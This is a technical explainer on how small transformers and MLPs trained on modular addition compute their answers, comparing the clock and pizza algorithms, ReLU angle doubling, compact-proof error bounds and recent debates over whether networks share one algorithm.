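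The pattern was clearer when Zhong and colleagues isolated single circles by replacing the number embeddings with their projection onto the plane of one circle, leaving all the other weights unchanged. Model A's accuracy fell to zero at particular values of a − b, as expected from the antipodal failure, whereas Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b. Model B's logits did vary with a + b, which neither formula predicts. The researchers suspect the clock's last step, choosing the answer, becomes unreliable when only one circle is left.

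Model A answered 32.8% of all problems correctly with one circle and 91.4% with its three largest circles. The one-circle accuracy is low partly because of opposite pairs and partly because, at a single frequency, neighbouring answers on the circle score only 0.6% lower than the correct one, even when a equals b. Small errors can therefore make any sum come out wrong, so the values of a − b at which accuracy disappears are better evidence for the pizza algorithm than the overall accuracy.

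Zhong and colleagues also compared all the logits that Model A produced from each isolated circle, for correct and incorrect answers alike, with the two formulas. They measured how much of the variance each formula explained:

| Circle's frequency | Clock formula | Pizza formula |
|---|---|---|
| 17 | 75.4% | 99.2% |
| 3 | 75.6% | 99.2% |
| 44 | 75.4% | 99.3% |

The clock formula's 75% means little because the two formulas overlap so much. They differ only by the factor |cos(w(a−b)/2)|, whose average is 2/π and whose average square is 1/2. The best multiple of the clock formula therefore explains (2/π)² ÷ 1/2, or 81%, of the variance in perfect pizza logits. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, confirmed this on artificial logits and found the same 81% when they fitted the pizza formula to perfect clock logits. They conclude that explained variance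 alone does not distinguish the algorithms. Model A's 99% for the pizza formula is still informative, because a network that followed the clock formula exactly would have scored only 81%.

These logits are better evidence for the averaging than for any particular way of doubling the angle. Zhong and colleagues prove that the factor cos(w(a−b)/2) appears in every weighted sum of cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb that gives a and b the same coefficients. Any neuron that takes such a sum as input receives a weaker signal when a and b are far apart, whatever nonlinear function it applies next. They therefore define the algorithm by its dependence on a − b rather than by a specific circuit.

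### Why several circles are enough

Two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. With Model A's three frequencies, the formula for the midpoint's distance from the centre gives the following values when the inputs differ by 2, 10 or 26:

| a − b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.237 | 0.949 | 0.027 | 1.213 |
| 10 | 0.931 | 0.027 | 0.133 | 1.091 |
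| 26 | 0.027 | 0.530 | 0.339 | 0.896 |

Each row is the worst case for one of the circles, and in each row at least one other circle has a much longer midpoint. The output layer adds the scores from all the circles, so the others can compensate for the one that fails. If the network weights the circles equally, the total still varies with the difference between a and b, but it never falls below 0.896, out of a maximum of 3.

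He and colleagues worked out what happens when a network uses every available frequency. They analysed a version with squares in place of absolute values, where the factor becomes cos²(w(a−b)/2). Multiplying it out splits the logit into three waves:

```
cos²(w(a−b)/2) cos w(a+b−c)
  = ½ cos w(a+b−c) + ¼ cos w(2a−c) + ¼ cos w(2b−c)
```

Each wave peaks at its own candidate, and summing over all frequencies turns the three waves into three spikes. The tallest is at the correct answer, a + b, and two false spikes, half as tall, are at 2a and 2b. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the tallest spike is at 8 and the false ones are at 6 and 10. The difference in height is the same for every pair of different numbers, including pairs that are nearly opposite at some frequency. Once training has made the weights large enough, softmax gives nearly all the probability to the correct answer.

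Most networks with learned embeddings use only a handful of frequencies. A theorem by McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, suggests why so few can separate the correct answer from the others. They modelled the logits as a sum of waves cos w(a+b−c) at randomly chosen frequencies and bounded the number of waves needed for the correct answer to lead by a given margin. By their formula, with four frequencies modulo 59, the probability is at least one half that the correct answer's logit, which is 4, exceeds every other logit by more than 0.4. For a modulus a hundred times larger, eight frequencies are enough. The number of frequencies also grew roughly with the logarithm of the modulus in the clock, pizza and MLP networks they trained. But the theorem omits the factor that weakens distant pairs,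 so it explains how several circles separate neighbouring answers but not how they compensate for the antipodal failure.

### Accompanying circles

Model A also had a more direct remedy. For each of its three main circles, Zhong and colleagues found another at twice the frequency, which they call an accompanying pizza. Doubling the frequency doubles every number's angle, so numbers that were opposite on the main circle coincide on the accompanying one. On the 12-hour clock, 10 and 4 move from 300 and 120 degrees to 600 and 240, which are the same position, so their midpoint is as far from the centre as it can be.

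No further doubling is necessary, because half the sum of two doubled angles is already w(a+b). For 10 + 4, the midpoint is at 240 degrees, and the answer, 2 o'clock, is at 60 degrees on the main circle, exactly opposite. The network therefore reads the midpoint with a minus sign:

```
logit(c) = −cos w(a−b) × cos w(a+b−c)
```

Here w is still the main circle's value. The first factor is +1 for pairs that are opposite on the main circle and −1 for equal inputs, so the accompanying circle helps where the main circle fails and interferes where it is strong. This interference is harmless if the accompanying circle has less weight. At half the main circle's weight, the combined factor in front of cos w(a+b−c) stays between 0.5 and 0.75 for every pair, whereas the main circle's factor alone falls from 1 to 0.

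The formula explained about 97% of the variance in the logits that Model A produced from each accompanying circle. It is less clear how much these circles contributed to the finished network's accuracy. On their own, they reached 16.7%. Keeping only the first six principal components of the embedding, which form the three main circles, gave the 91.4% accuracy. The paper also reports that the three main circles can reach 99.7%, and an appendix gives this figure for Model A after removing the accompanying circles. Both results could hold if the removal left other small but useful directions in place, but the paper does not explain the difference.

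They may matter more early in training. In a constant-attention network trained for only 600 passes through the data, removing a similar circle lowered accuracy from 99.7% to 97.9%. Zhong and colleagues conjecture that these circles form to compensate for the antipodal failure and that weight decay, a training penalty on large weights, later makes them unimportant.

Later work found the same correction inside individual neurons, where it was strong enough to hide the pizza pattern. In *Modular Addition Without Black-Boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with constant attention on addition modulo 59 and studied one closely. Its attention layer could not multiply, yet the clock formula fitted its logits better than the pizza formula, with an R² of 0.98 against 0.86. They then split each ReLU into z/2 and |z|/2 and traced each half's contribution to the logits. For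 the absolute-value half alone, the pizza formula fitted better, with an R² of 0.99 against 0.85 for the clock.

The difference came from a weak second wave in the neurons' pre-activations. It had twice the main frequency in most of the neurons, and in about 84% of neurons across networks with other random starting weights. The z/2 part of the ReLU passes this wave on unchanged, and it reaches the logits as a negative multiple of cos w(a−b) cos w(a+b−c), the same term an accompanying circle supplies. This term strengthens the weak logits of nearly opposite pairs, so the total depends much less on a − b. A researcher who compared only the total logits with the two formulas would have classified this network as a clock.

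## How a layer of ReLU neurons doubles an angle

Zhong and colleagues ran the MLP in a pizza network on all 3,481 pairs of inputs modulo 59 and confirmed from the outputs that it doubles the midpoint's angle. This test doesn't show how the neurons produce the doubling, and trained networks do not contain the four neat absolute values of the worked example. Yip and colleagues found the mechanism in their constant-attention network, whose MLP has 512 ReLU neurons.

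### One neuron's contribution

As before, the midpoint lies in the direction s = w(a+b)/2, at a signed distance r = cos(w(a−b)/2) from the centre. A neuron's input weights point in some direction φ in this plane, called its input phase, so its pre-activation is proportional to r cos(s − φ). The ReLU sets the negative half of this wave to zero. The neuron then adds a multiple of cos(wc − ψ) to the logit of each candidate c, where ψ is its output phase. This raises the scores of candidates whose angle wc is near ψ.

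In the trained network, the output phase ψ is almost exactly twice the input phase φ. The neurons form groups at four frequencies (12, 18, 21 and 22). In most neurons, one frequency explains more than 96% of the variance in the pre-activation and more than 98% in the output weights. For the group at frequency 12, the line ψ = 2φ fits with an R² above 0.99.

The pattern is visible even in raw weights. Yip, Agrawal and Gross, in *ReLU MLPs Can Compute Numerical Integration*, a poster on an earlier version of the work, print the weights of 44 neurons that read two coordinates, x and y. Four of them are:

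| Input weights on (x, y) | Direction φ | Weight on one output direction |
|---|---|---|
| (0.530, −1.135) | 295° | 1.326 |
| (−0.443, 1.336) | 108° | 1.255 |
| (1.143, 0.435) | 21° | −1.162 |
| (−1.285, −0.644) | 207° | −1.423 |

The first two neurons point in nearly opposite directions but have nearly the same output weight. The other two are roughly at right angles to them, and their output weights have the opposite sign. We would expect both if the layer doubles the phase, because doubling turns a 180° difference into 360°, which is the same angle, and a 90° difference into 180°.

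### Eight neurons at work

A small example shows why this arrangement doubles the midpoint's angle. Place eight neurons 45 degrees apart, and give each an output of length 1 in the direction 2φ. For 10 + 3 on the 12-hour clock, the midpoint is 0.259 from the centre at 15 degrees, and only four neurons are active:

| Neuron's direction φ | Activation | Output direction 2φ |
|---|---|---|
| 315° | 0.129 | 270° |
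| 0° | 0.250 | 0° |
| 45° | 0.224 | 90° |
| 90° | 0.067 | 180° |

Adding the four outputs gives (0.250 − 0.067, 0.224 − 0.129), or (0.183, 0.095), at an angle of 27.4 degrees. The four absolute values in the previous section gave the same point, because each absolute value is the sum of two opposite ReLU neurons. For a midpoint on the other side of the centre, at 195 degrees, the other four neurons are active and their outputs point in the same four directions, so the layer gives the same answer for opposite midpoints.

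Using sixteen evenly spaced neurons instead of eight cuts the largest possible error from 3.2 degrees to less than 0.4. As the number of neurons grows, the sum approaches an integral that gives the doubled angle exactly.

### The integral

A cosine with its negative half removed is a sum of ordinary waves:

```
max(0, cos x) = 1/π + (1/2) cos x + (2/3π) cos 2x
                − (2/15π) cos 4x + (2/35π) cos 6x − …
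```

The doubling comes from the cos 2x term, the second harmonic. We set x = s − φ, multiply the series by the output weight cos(wc − 2φ), and integrate over all phases φ. The product of two waves in φ integrates to zero over a full turn unless their frequencies match. The output weight has frequency 2 in φ, so only the second harmonic survives. It contributes 2/(3π) × π cos(2s − wc) = (2/3) cos(2s − wc).

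The distance r only rescales this result. If r is positive, it comes out of the ReLU as a factor. If it is negative, the ReLU's input changes sign, which is the same as shifting x by 180 degrees. That shift moves cos 2x by a full turn and leaves it unchanged, so the factor is |r| in both cases:

```
∫ max(0, r cos(s − φ)) cos(wc − 2φ) dφ
    = (2/3) |r| cos(2s − wc)
    = (2/3) |cos(w(a−b)/2)| cos w(a+b−c)
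```

This is the pizza formula for the logits, including the factor that makes them smaller for distant pairs. The angle doubles because the ReLU's second harmonic matches the doubled output phases.

The derivation also explains why He and colleagues could replace the ReLU with |z| or z² after training but not with z or z³. Applied to a cosine, |z| and z² produce a second harmonic, but z and z³ produce only odd harmonics. The exponential function, which is not symmetric but produces a second harmonic, also kept the network fully accurate.

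Yip and colleagues describe the layer as performing numerical integration, or quadrature, which approximates the area under a curve by adding up rectangles. When the neurons of one frequency are sorted by phase, each corresponds to a rectangle whose width is the neuron's overall weight and whose height is the value of the integrand at its phase. The layer's output is the total area. In an earlier abstract, they contrast this with the idea that neurons are on-off switches that detect features. Only the weighted sum of many neurons provides the doubled angle, and no single neuron in the group detects it.

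### Uneven phases

The trained phases are less regular than those in the example. At frequency 12, the gaps between neighbouring phases have a mean of 0.054 radians, or about 3 degrees, and a standard deviation of 0.049 radians. The mean implies around 116 neurons. Phases drawn at random would have gaps about as irregular, though Yip and colleagues call the trained phases roughly uniform.

The phases can be unevenly spaced, as long as the clusters and gaps offset one another in certain averages. Multiplying out the waves shows that the unwanted terms cancel if the weighted average cosine and sine of the phases are zero after the phases are multiplied by each of 1, 2, 3, 4 and the larger even numbers. He et al. measured these averages for multipliers 1 to 4 in their network for addition modulo 23, and all were close to zero.

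They also built networks of 128 neurons with phases confined to part of the circle. The loss was 4.82 for an arc of 72 degrees, 0.002 for 144 degrees and 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for the full circle. An arc of 216 degrees gave a lower loss than one of 288, apparently because the doubled phases are slightly better balanced on the shorter arc. Their average vector has length 0.16 on that arc and 0.19 on the longer one.

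To measure the error in their own network, Yip and colleagues split the ReLU into z/2 and |z|/2. The z/2 half contains no second harmonic, so its integral is zero. For the |z|/2 half, they compared the neurons' actual sum with the integral on all inputs and found an error of 3% to 5% of the integral's average size. With equal weights, 116 random phases would typically give an error of about a third, so the learned phases and weights are much better balanced than chance, even though the gaps look random.

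Training produces the doubled phases. He et al. analysed neurons that square their input and start with very small weights. Gradient descent rotates a neuron's two phases at speeds proportional to the sine of 2φ − ψ, until ψ = 2φ. The weights grow at a rate proportional to the cosine of the same difference, so neurons whose phases are closest to ψ = 2φ grow fastest. Phases that start evenly spread over the circle stay evenly spread. The result for ReLU neurons is more limited. Once the phases are aligned, the gradient at the main frequency keeps them aligned, while small components at other frequencies appear.

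*Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) proves that random phases are sufficient when a ReLU layer has enough neurons. Each neuron has a separate random phase for each of the two inputs, and its output phase is the sum of those two phases. As the layer widens, the probability that the correct answer scores highest approaches 1.

### Bounding the error without trying every input

Measuring the 3% to 5% error required running through the inputs, but Yip and colleagues also derived an upper bound that can be computed without doing so. The curve that the rectangles approximate never has a slope greater than 2, whatever a, b and c are. Within each rectangle, the curve can therefore differ from the rectangle's height by at most twice the distance from the neuron's phase. Adding these differences over all the neurons gives a bound that holds for every input. A second term covers the small departures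 from ψ = 2φ.

| Frequency | Actual relative error | Bound |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 18 | 0.03 | 0.49 |
| 21 | 0.05 | 0.54 |
| 22 | 0.03 | 0.48 |

A bound of 1 would be worthless, because predicting zero for every input would do as well. All four bounds are below 1, but they are 10 to 16 times the actual errors. One reason is that the method ignores cancellation. If the rectangles are too crowded in one region and too sparse in the next, the two errors partly offset each other, and the researchers did not find a way to calculate by how much with little compute.

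The bounds also leave out the z/2 half of the ReLU, the biases, the weaker frequencies and the path that bypasses the MLP. When Yip and colleagues applied the method to the whole ReLU, the bound at frequency 12 was 0.55, larger than the average output of 0.42. Even the best bound in the table would not guarantee correct answers, because neighbouring candidates differ by less than 1% at a single frequency.

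The saving over enumeration is still large. Running the MLP on all 3,481 pairs takes about 228 million multiplications (3,481 × 512 × 128, where 128 is the width of the residual stream). A method that reads each weight once and then handles each pair in a single step would need about 69,000 operations, roughly 3,300 times fewer. Once the phases and weights are known, the number of steps needed to compute the error bound grows only with the number of neurons plus the modulus, here 512 + 59. These figures ignore constant factors, and the paper reports no measured running times. It also leaves to future work a complete description of the MLP that one could check in fewer than 59 × 512 steps.

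The account fits many other networks, but not all. Of 151 networks trained from different random starts, 100 had neurons whose input weights all shared a main frequency with their own output weights. In 78 of those 100, the doubled-phase relation held with an R² above 0.9 at every main frequency. For 82% of the 358 main frequencies in the 100 networks, all the measured integration errors were below 0.1, and the median bound was about 47% of the output's average size.

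### Compression as a standard for explanations

A table of inputs and outputs predicts a layer perfectly without explaining how it works, so Yip and colleagues judge an explanation by how much work it saves in predicting the layer's output. This standard comes from *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024), which turned explanations of small transformers into proofs that the models reach a certain accuracy. Anyone can prove a model's accuracy by trying every input, but someone who knows how the model works should be able to write a shorter proof.

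Their models, which had no MLP, picked the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Trying every input took about 2⁴⁷ operations and showed that average accuracy was 99.9%. A proof that treated the attention circuits separately took about 2²⁵ operations and guaranteed 95.3%, while one that took about 2²¹ guaranteed only 70.2%. The guarantee weakens because the proof must use a worst-case bound for whatever the explanation leaves out, so it counts small unexplained errors in different parts of the model as adding up, even though they may largely cancel in practice.

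Under this method, an incorrect explanation can lead to a weak guarantee or none, but not a false one, because the proof checks the explanation against the actual weights. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) used the method to compare rival explanations of one-layer ReLU networks that combine permutations of five objects. Two earlier teams had described different algorithms for the task, and neither description led to a useful guarantee. The paper's new explanation gave a proof three times faster than trying every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. The explanation may not fit some of the networks for which the guarantee was weak.

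However, a weak bound can mean either that the explanation is wrong or that the mathematics used to turn it into a bound is too crude. The integration account is an example of the second case. At frequency 12, it predicts the relevant part of the output to within 5%, but the proof guarantees only that the prediction is within 70%. The measured error is better evidence than the bound that the mechanism is right, although the bound better supports the claim that the description can replace enumeration.

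*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) calls compact proofs a gold standard but notes that nobody knows how to get informative bounds for much larger models. The problem is easier without a guaranteed bound. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate a ReLU network's average output from its weights, in some cases over 100 times more efficiently than by running random inputs. Their main results are for networks with random weights, which contain no learned algorithm to explain.

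## Whether trained networks really contain two algorithms

The network that Yip and colleagues analyzed averages its inputs, but it would look like a clock network from its logits alone. Cases like this raise the question of whether "clock" and "pizza" describe a real division between trained networks. Zhong and colleagues argued in 2023 that they do. Their result looked like a counterexample to the universality hypothesis, the idea that networks trained on the same data learn similar internal solutions. If that hypothesis fails on a task this small, analyzing one network may reveal little about others. In 2025, two teams with some members in common, McCracken and colleagues and Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, replied that both kinds of network run the same algorithm.

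### Two scores for sorting networks

To classify many networks automatically, Zhong and colleagues defined two scores. The first, *gradient symmetricity*, compares how the logit for a candidate answer c responds to small changes in the embeddings of the two numbers, a and b. The gradient for each number is the direction in which moving its embedding raises the logit fastest. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients, averaged over many choices of a, b and c.

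In the pizza algorithm, the MLP receives only the sum of the two points, so moving either point has the same effect and the cosine between the two gradients is 1. In the clock algorithm, the effect of moving one point depends on where the other one is. Differentiating the ideal clock's logit gives gradients at the angles w(c−b) and w(c−a). For 10 + 3 and the candidate 1 o'clock, these angles are 300 and 90 degrees. Over all pairs of inputs, the cosines average to zero. Zhong and colleagues measured an average cosine of 99.37% for their pizza network, Model A, and 33.36% for their clock network, Model B. Model B is therefore far from symmetric, but its average is also well above the ideal clock's zero.

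Model A's score mostly reflects its architecture. Constant attention applies the same linear map to both embeddings, and the only asymmetry is an extra copy of b's embedding, which reaches the last token through the residual stream, so the model could hardly have scored much lower. The score is more informative for networks with learned attention, which may or may not be symmetric.

The second score, *distance irrelevance*, measures how little the correct answer's logit depends on a − b:

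```
        average, over all differences d, of the standard
        deviation of correct logits with a − b = d
q  =  ────────────────────────────────────────────────────
        standard deviation of all correct logits
```

In an ideal pizza network, all pairs with the same difference a − b have the same correct logit, so q is 0. If the correct logits vary independently of a − b, q is close to 1. Model A scored 0.17 and Model B 0.85. Zhong and colleagues describe values up to 0.4 as typical of the pizza algorithm and higher values as typical of the clock. An ideal clock has no score, because its correct logits are all equal and the formula becomes zero divided by zero. A high score in a real clock therefore measures its imperfections, such as the unexplained variation with a + b in Model B.

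When the scores conflict, Zhong and colleagues identify the pizza algorithm by low distance irrelevance and use high gradient symmetricity to rule out the clock algorithm.

### Blending constant and learned attention

Models A and B differ only in their attention, so Zhong and colleagues trained networks in between. They replaced each head's attention matrix M with

```
M' = αM + (1 − α)J
```

where J is a matrix of ones and α is the *attention rate*. Setting α to 0 gives constant attention, and setting it to 1 gives ordinary attention.

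Most one-layer networks with circular embeddings had either low gradient symmetricity or low distance irrelevance, as expected if there are two separate algorithms. With a residual stream of width 128, networks switched from pizza to clock as the attention rate rose. When the width also varied, from 32 to 512, wider networks switched at higher attention rates, and the boundary was almost a straight line. The researchers suggest that widening a network helps its linear layers more than its attention, because the linear layers then handle longer vectors while each attention weight is still a single number.

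If the trend continues, a wide enough network should learn the pizza algorithm even with ordinary attention. The team obtained one such network at width 1,024 after several tries, with a distance irrelevance of 0.156 and a gradient symmetricity of 0.995. This is better evidence for a distinct pizza algorithm than Model A, because this network's architecture allowed its attention to multiply. In another network with ordinary attention, a pizza-like pattern appeared early in training and then faded.

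The team also considers hybrids likely, with some circles used as clocks and others as pizzas. The mod-113 network of Nanda and colleagues partly fits this description, since its attention heads multiply at only two of its five frequencies.

The switch between algorithms also appeared with a different activation function, with an added equals sign, and with separate embeddings for the first and second number. Another kind of network had no attention, and its single ReLU layer received the two embeddings side by side instead of added together. Surprisingly, these networks generally had very high distance irrelevance, like clocks. Since they had no attention weights, a clock-like score is not enough to show that attention does the multiplying.

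### Networks without visible circles

These comparisons leave out most of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained. To find networks with circular embeddings, the team checked how closely each of the embedding's first four principal components followed a single wave, and kept networks with an average score of at least 99.5%. The share that passed was 34.31% for one-layer transformers, and 9.95%, 11.55% and 6.08% for those with two, three and four layers. In plots, some of the rejected embeddings looked like lines or three-dimensional loops, which the team left for future study.

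McCracken and colleagues say they have explained these shapes. In a network trained modulo 91, the first two principal components had frequency 35 and formed a circle, and the next two had frequency 8 and formed another. Plotting the first component against the third mixed the two frequencies and produced a tangled curve, although both circles were intact.

This explains some of the pictures, but not the low scores. The circularity score is computed separately for each component, so a pure wave at frequency 35 and a pure wave at frequency 8 would both get the full score. A network fails only if single components contain several frequencies. PCA can cause that too, by mixing the directions of two circles of about the same size. McCracken and colleagues do not show how many of the rejected networks this would explain.

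### The approximate Chinese remainder theorem

The common algorithm that McCracken and colleagues propose is named after the Chinese remainder theorem. Since 91 is 7 × 13, the remainders after division by 7 and by 13 together determine a number modulo 91. For example, numbers with remainder 3 after division by 7 are 3, 10, 17, 24 and so on, while those with remainder 10 after division by 13 are 10, 23, 36 and so on. The only number below 91 in both series is 10. You can therefore add modulo 91 by adding modulo 7 and modulo 13 separately, then finding the number that fits both results.

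Modulo 66, a wave with frequency 11 repeats every 6 steps, so its value depends only on the remainder after division by 6. Modulo 67, which is prime, no wave repeats exactly in this way, but at frequency 11, six steps still come within 5.4 degrees of a full turn, so 0, 6 and 12 have similar values. McCracken and colleagues call a set of numbers that lie close together on the circle for a given frequency an *approximate coset*. Each ReLU neuron is active on one of these sets. Neurons at one frequency narrow the answer to a set of likely candidates, and the output layer adds up several frequencies to find the candidate that all the sets share.

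To test this account, the team trained ten networks at each of many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They then replaced each first-layer neuron's pre-activation with the sum of a wave in *a* and a wave in *b* at the same frequency. For MLPs and for transformers with constant or learned attention, all ten networks kept 100% accuracy over a large part of the range of settings. In deeper transformers, neurons after the first layer also needed waves in *a* + *b*.

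The evidence for a link to the theorem is mixed. Networks trained modulo 66 were biased towards frequencies that repeat exactly, as the theorem would suggest, but 100,000 MLPs trained modulo 91 from different random starts showed no such bias. The analogy is also loose for prime moduli. In the theorem, no single remainder determines the answer, whereas a single frequency modulo 59 separates all 59 answers, though only narrowly.

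This account leaves open how a network computes each wave. McCracken and colleagues compare it to breadth-first search, a way to explore a graph that programmers can implement with different data structures, and they accept that pizza and clock circuits may be very different implementations. A network that averages its inputs and one that multiplies them would both fit the account, so it unifies the networks without contradicting what Zhong and colleagues said about their operations.

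### A disc or a torus, but no circle

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues make a stronger claim, about the vectors that the MLP receives. They start from the form that McCracken and colleagues had fitted to first-layer neurons, which they call a *simple neuron*:

```
z = cos(wa + φ₁) + cos(wb + φ₂)
  = cos φ₁ cos wa − sin φ₁ sin wa
    + cos φ₂ cos wb − sin φ₂ sin wb
```

Because the phases φ₁ and φ₂ are fixed for each neuron, every pre-activation at this frequency is a weighted sum of the same four numbers: cos wa, sin wa, cos wb and sin wb. As a and b vary, these four coordinates trace a torus, the surface formed by combining two independent circles.

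If φ₁ equals φ₂ in every neuron, the weights on a's coordinates match those on b's, so the neurons depend only on cos wa + cos wb and sin wa + sin wb. By the theorem, the pre-activations then form the disc of the pizza algorithm, while phases that vary independently give a torus. Neither case gives the clock algorithm's circle, (cos w(a+b), sin w(a+b)).

The definition of a simple neuron almost immediately rules out the circle, because no weighted sum of the four numbers can produce the products that the circle requires. The theorem therefore applies to a trained network only to the extent that measurements show its neurons are simple.

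The torus also requires the two phases to vary separately. If the gap between them is constant, the result is another disc, because the gap only rotates one circle before the sum. Zhong and colleagues saw this in a pizza network with separate embeddings for the two numbers. The network's two circles did not line up, so its logits peaked at a shifted value of a − b.

The gap between the phases determines which pairs a neuron has trouble with. The sum of two cosines can be written as a product:

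```
z = 2 cos( (w(a−b) + φ₁ − φ₂)/2 )
      × cos( (w(a+b) + φ₁ + φ₂)/2 )
```

With equal phases, the first cosine is zero for opposite numbers such as 10 and 4 on the 12-hour clock. If φ₁ is 90 degrees ahead of φ₂, the cosine has size 0.71 for that pair and is zero for pairs such as 4 and 1 instead. A group of neurons with many different phase differences therefore responds to every pair, so a network with a torus avoids the antipodal failure. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a torus and nearly even activity across all pairs in the networks that concatenate their embeddings.

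Several architectures almost determine the shape before training. Networks that add the two embeddings before the first layer, such as those of He and colleagues, have equal phases by construction. Networks with constant attention have nearly equal phases, because only the extra copy of b's embedding separates them. A transformer with learned attention is therefore the real test.

### Comparing hundreds of networks

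Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues trained four architectures on addition modulo 59: an MLP that receives the sum of the embeddings, an MLP that receives them side by side, and transformers with constant and learned attention. The main text describes 703 networks drawn from the four architectures, but two appendices give 703 for each, which would total 2,812. The appendices are probably right, because 703 is not divisible by four.

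For each neuron, the team recorded the pair (a, b) that activated it most. A neuron whose phases are equal responds most strongly when a equals b. The team compared the distributions of these pairs across architectures using maximum mean discrepancy, a distance between two distributions that is zero when they are identical. They also applied it to the two scores of Zhong and colleagues, computing gradient symmetricity from all 205,379 combinations of a, b and c rather than the 100 sampled in the original work.

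| Architectures compared | Neurons' strongest inputs | Gradient symmetricity | Distance irrelevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant and learned attention | 0.03 | 0.77 | 0.21 |
| Constant attention and summing MLP | 0.10 | 1.28 | 0.77 |
| Learned attention and summing MLP | 0.12 | 0.98 | 0.73 |
| Constant attention and concatenating MLP | 0.20 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| Learned attention and concatenating MLP | 0.17 | 1.26 | 1.11 |
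| Summing and concatenating MLPs | 0.29 | 1.38 | 1.25 |

The two transformers are the closest pair in every column. For the neurons' strongest inputs, the paper gives this pair's value as 0.034 in an appendix and 0.024 in a figure caption, both far below the rest of the column. The difference between the two transformers is still statistically significant, and the neurons in networks with learned attention deviated further from a = b.

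The older scores separate the transformers much better. The paper calls the 0.77 for gradient symmetricity an "extremely strong difference", yet concludes that the two groups are very close under all metrics. The paper is right that one cannot always determine a network's type of attention from either score, because the two groups overlap. Networks with learned attention cover a wide range between the two MLPs. This looks more like a continuum than two separate types, but one would not expect it if the type of attention made no difference.

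According to the same appendix, both transformers are far from vector addition. This is hard to reconcile with the main text, which presents vector addition as the shape they share. Gradients depend on everything between the embeddings and the logits, so they can differ even when the MLP's inputs look alike.

The researchers also used topology to test the shapes directly, counting connected pieces, loops and enclosed cavities. A disc has one piece and no loops, a circle has one loop, and a torus has two loops and a cavity. In 100 networks of each depth from one to three layers, the first layer mostly gave a disc for the transformers and the summing MLP, and a torus for the concatenating MLP. Later layers gave discs or circles. The method can miss a small hole, and every disc in the logits that the researchers checked by hand was such a mistake.

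### The disc inside Model B

Model B itself provides the most direct evidence against the original account. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues downloaded it from the earlier study's code repository and found that two directions contain over 99% of the variance in the pre-activations of its neurons tuned to frequency 21. The points form a disc, and the neurons are most active when a and b are close together, as in Model A.

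This is strong evidence against Zhong and colleagues' proposal that Model B's attention passes a finished circle of sums to the MLP. It is much weaker evidence against the original claim of Nanda and colleagues, who attributed the multiplication to attention and the MLP together. Yip and colleagues even describe the clock as the algorithm in which the MLP multiplies its inputs.

An apparent conflict over individual neurons has a similar explanation. Nanda and colleagues fitted activations after the ReLU and found that 433 of their 512 neurons closely followed polynomials that included products such as cos wa cos wb. McCracken and colleagues contrast this with their own fits, which needed no products in the first layer, but they fitted the pre-activations. Applying a ReLU to a sum of two waves creates products, so both descriptions can be correct.

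When only one circle was left, Model B's accuracy did not depend on a − b, unlike Model A's. A disc alone does not easily explain this, so Model B's MLP probably gets information about nearly opposite pairs in some other way.

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues describe a possible source. In transformers with learned attention, some first-layer neurons add a wave in a + b to the simple form, and they conclude that attention acts as a weak nonlinearity. Even a very small wave of this kind could matter. A simple neuron's two waves have a combined mean square of 1, but they nearly cancel for the most nearly opposite pairs modulo 59, leaving an amplitude of only 0.053. A wave in a + b that accounted for 1% of the variance would have an amplitude of 0.14, so it would be the larger signal for those pairs. A plot of the first two principal components would still show a disc.

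This calculation shows only that the 99% figure is compatible with a working clock term, and Model B may not have one of that size. McCracken and colleagues' replacement test suggests that such terms are often unnecessary, since many transformers with learned attention kept full accuracy without them. But those networks still had all their frequencies, so other circles could compensate for the weak pairs. A more decisive experiment would remove the waves in a + b from Model B's pre-activations, isolate one circle again, and check whether accuracy falls for opposite pairs.

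### What "the same algorithm" refers to

The two sides are mostly comparing different things:

| What is compared | Model A | Model B | Do they match? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract procedure | Several frequencies narrow down the answer | Several frequencies narrow down the answer | Yes |
| Shape at the MLP's input | Disc | Disc, possibly with small product terms | Nearly |
| Correct logit | Depends strongly on a − b | Depends little on a − b | No |
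| Operation available to attention | Addition only | Addition and multiplication | No |

McCracken and colleagues discuss this question using the neuroscientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the algorithm it uses and its physical implementation. They place their approximate remainder theorem at the first level, that of the problem, although they call it a universal abstract algorithm. By Marr's definitions, two networks could share it and still use different algorithms.

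Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer a more geometric version of the common algorithm. Their hypothesis is that all four architectures approximate one map from the torus to the circle:

```
(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) → (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃)
```

If the first two coordinates are the circular code for a and the last two are the code for b, these are the clock's angle-addition identities. But any network that starts with circular codes and ends with a circular code for the sum has to approximate this map, whatever its intermediate steps. The hypothesis is therefore close to a restatement of modular addition. Their finding that the intermediate representation is a disc in three architectures and a torus in the fourth is more informative. Even on their account, networks that compute the same function can have different intermediate shapes.

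In the workshop abstract *Unifying Mechanistic Interpretations of Neural Networks Trained on Modular Addition*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues find both patterns in both architectures, with "pizza" neurons in the first layer and "clock" interactions in later layers and the logits. On this account, the two names refer to successive stages of one computation, whereas Zhong and colleagues had used them for whole networks. The older usage continued in 2026, when Nguyen described the clock and the pizza as alternative algorithms, and Riemenschneider and Frank said that the mod-113 transformer runs the clock.

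The abstract procedure is enough to predict that both models should get worse when they lose frequencies, since fewer sets remain to narrow down the answer. One also has to know how the signal that reaches the logits depends on a − b to predict that Model A, reduced to one circle, will fail for numbers on opposite sides of it while Model B will not.

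## How attention heads read helical position embeddings

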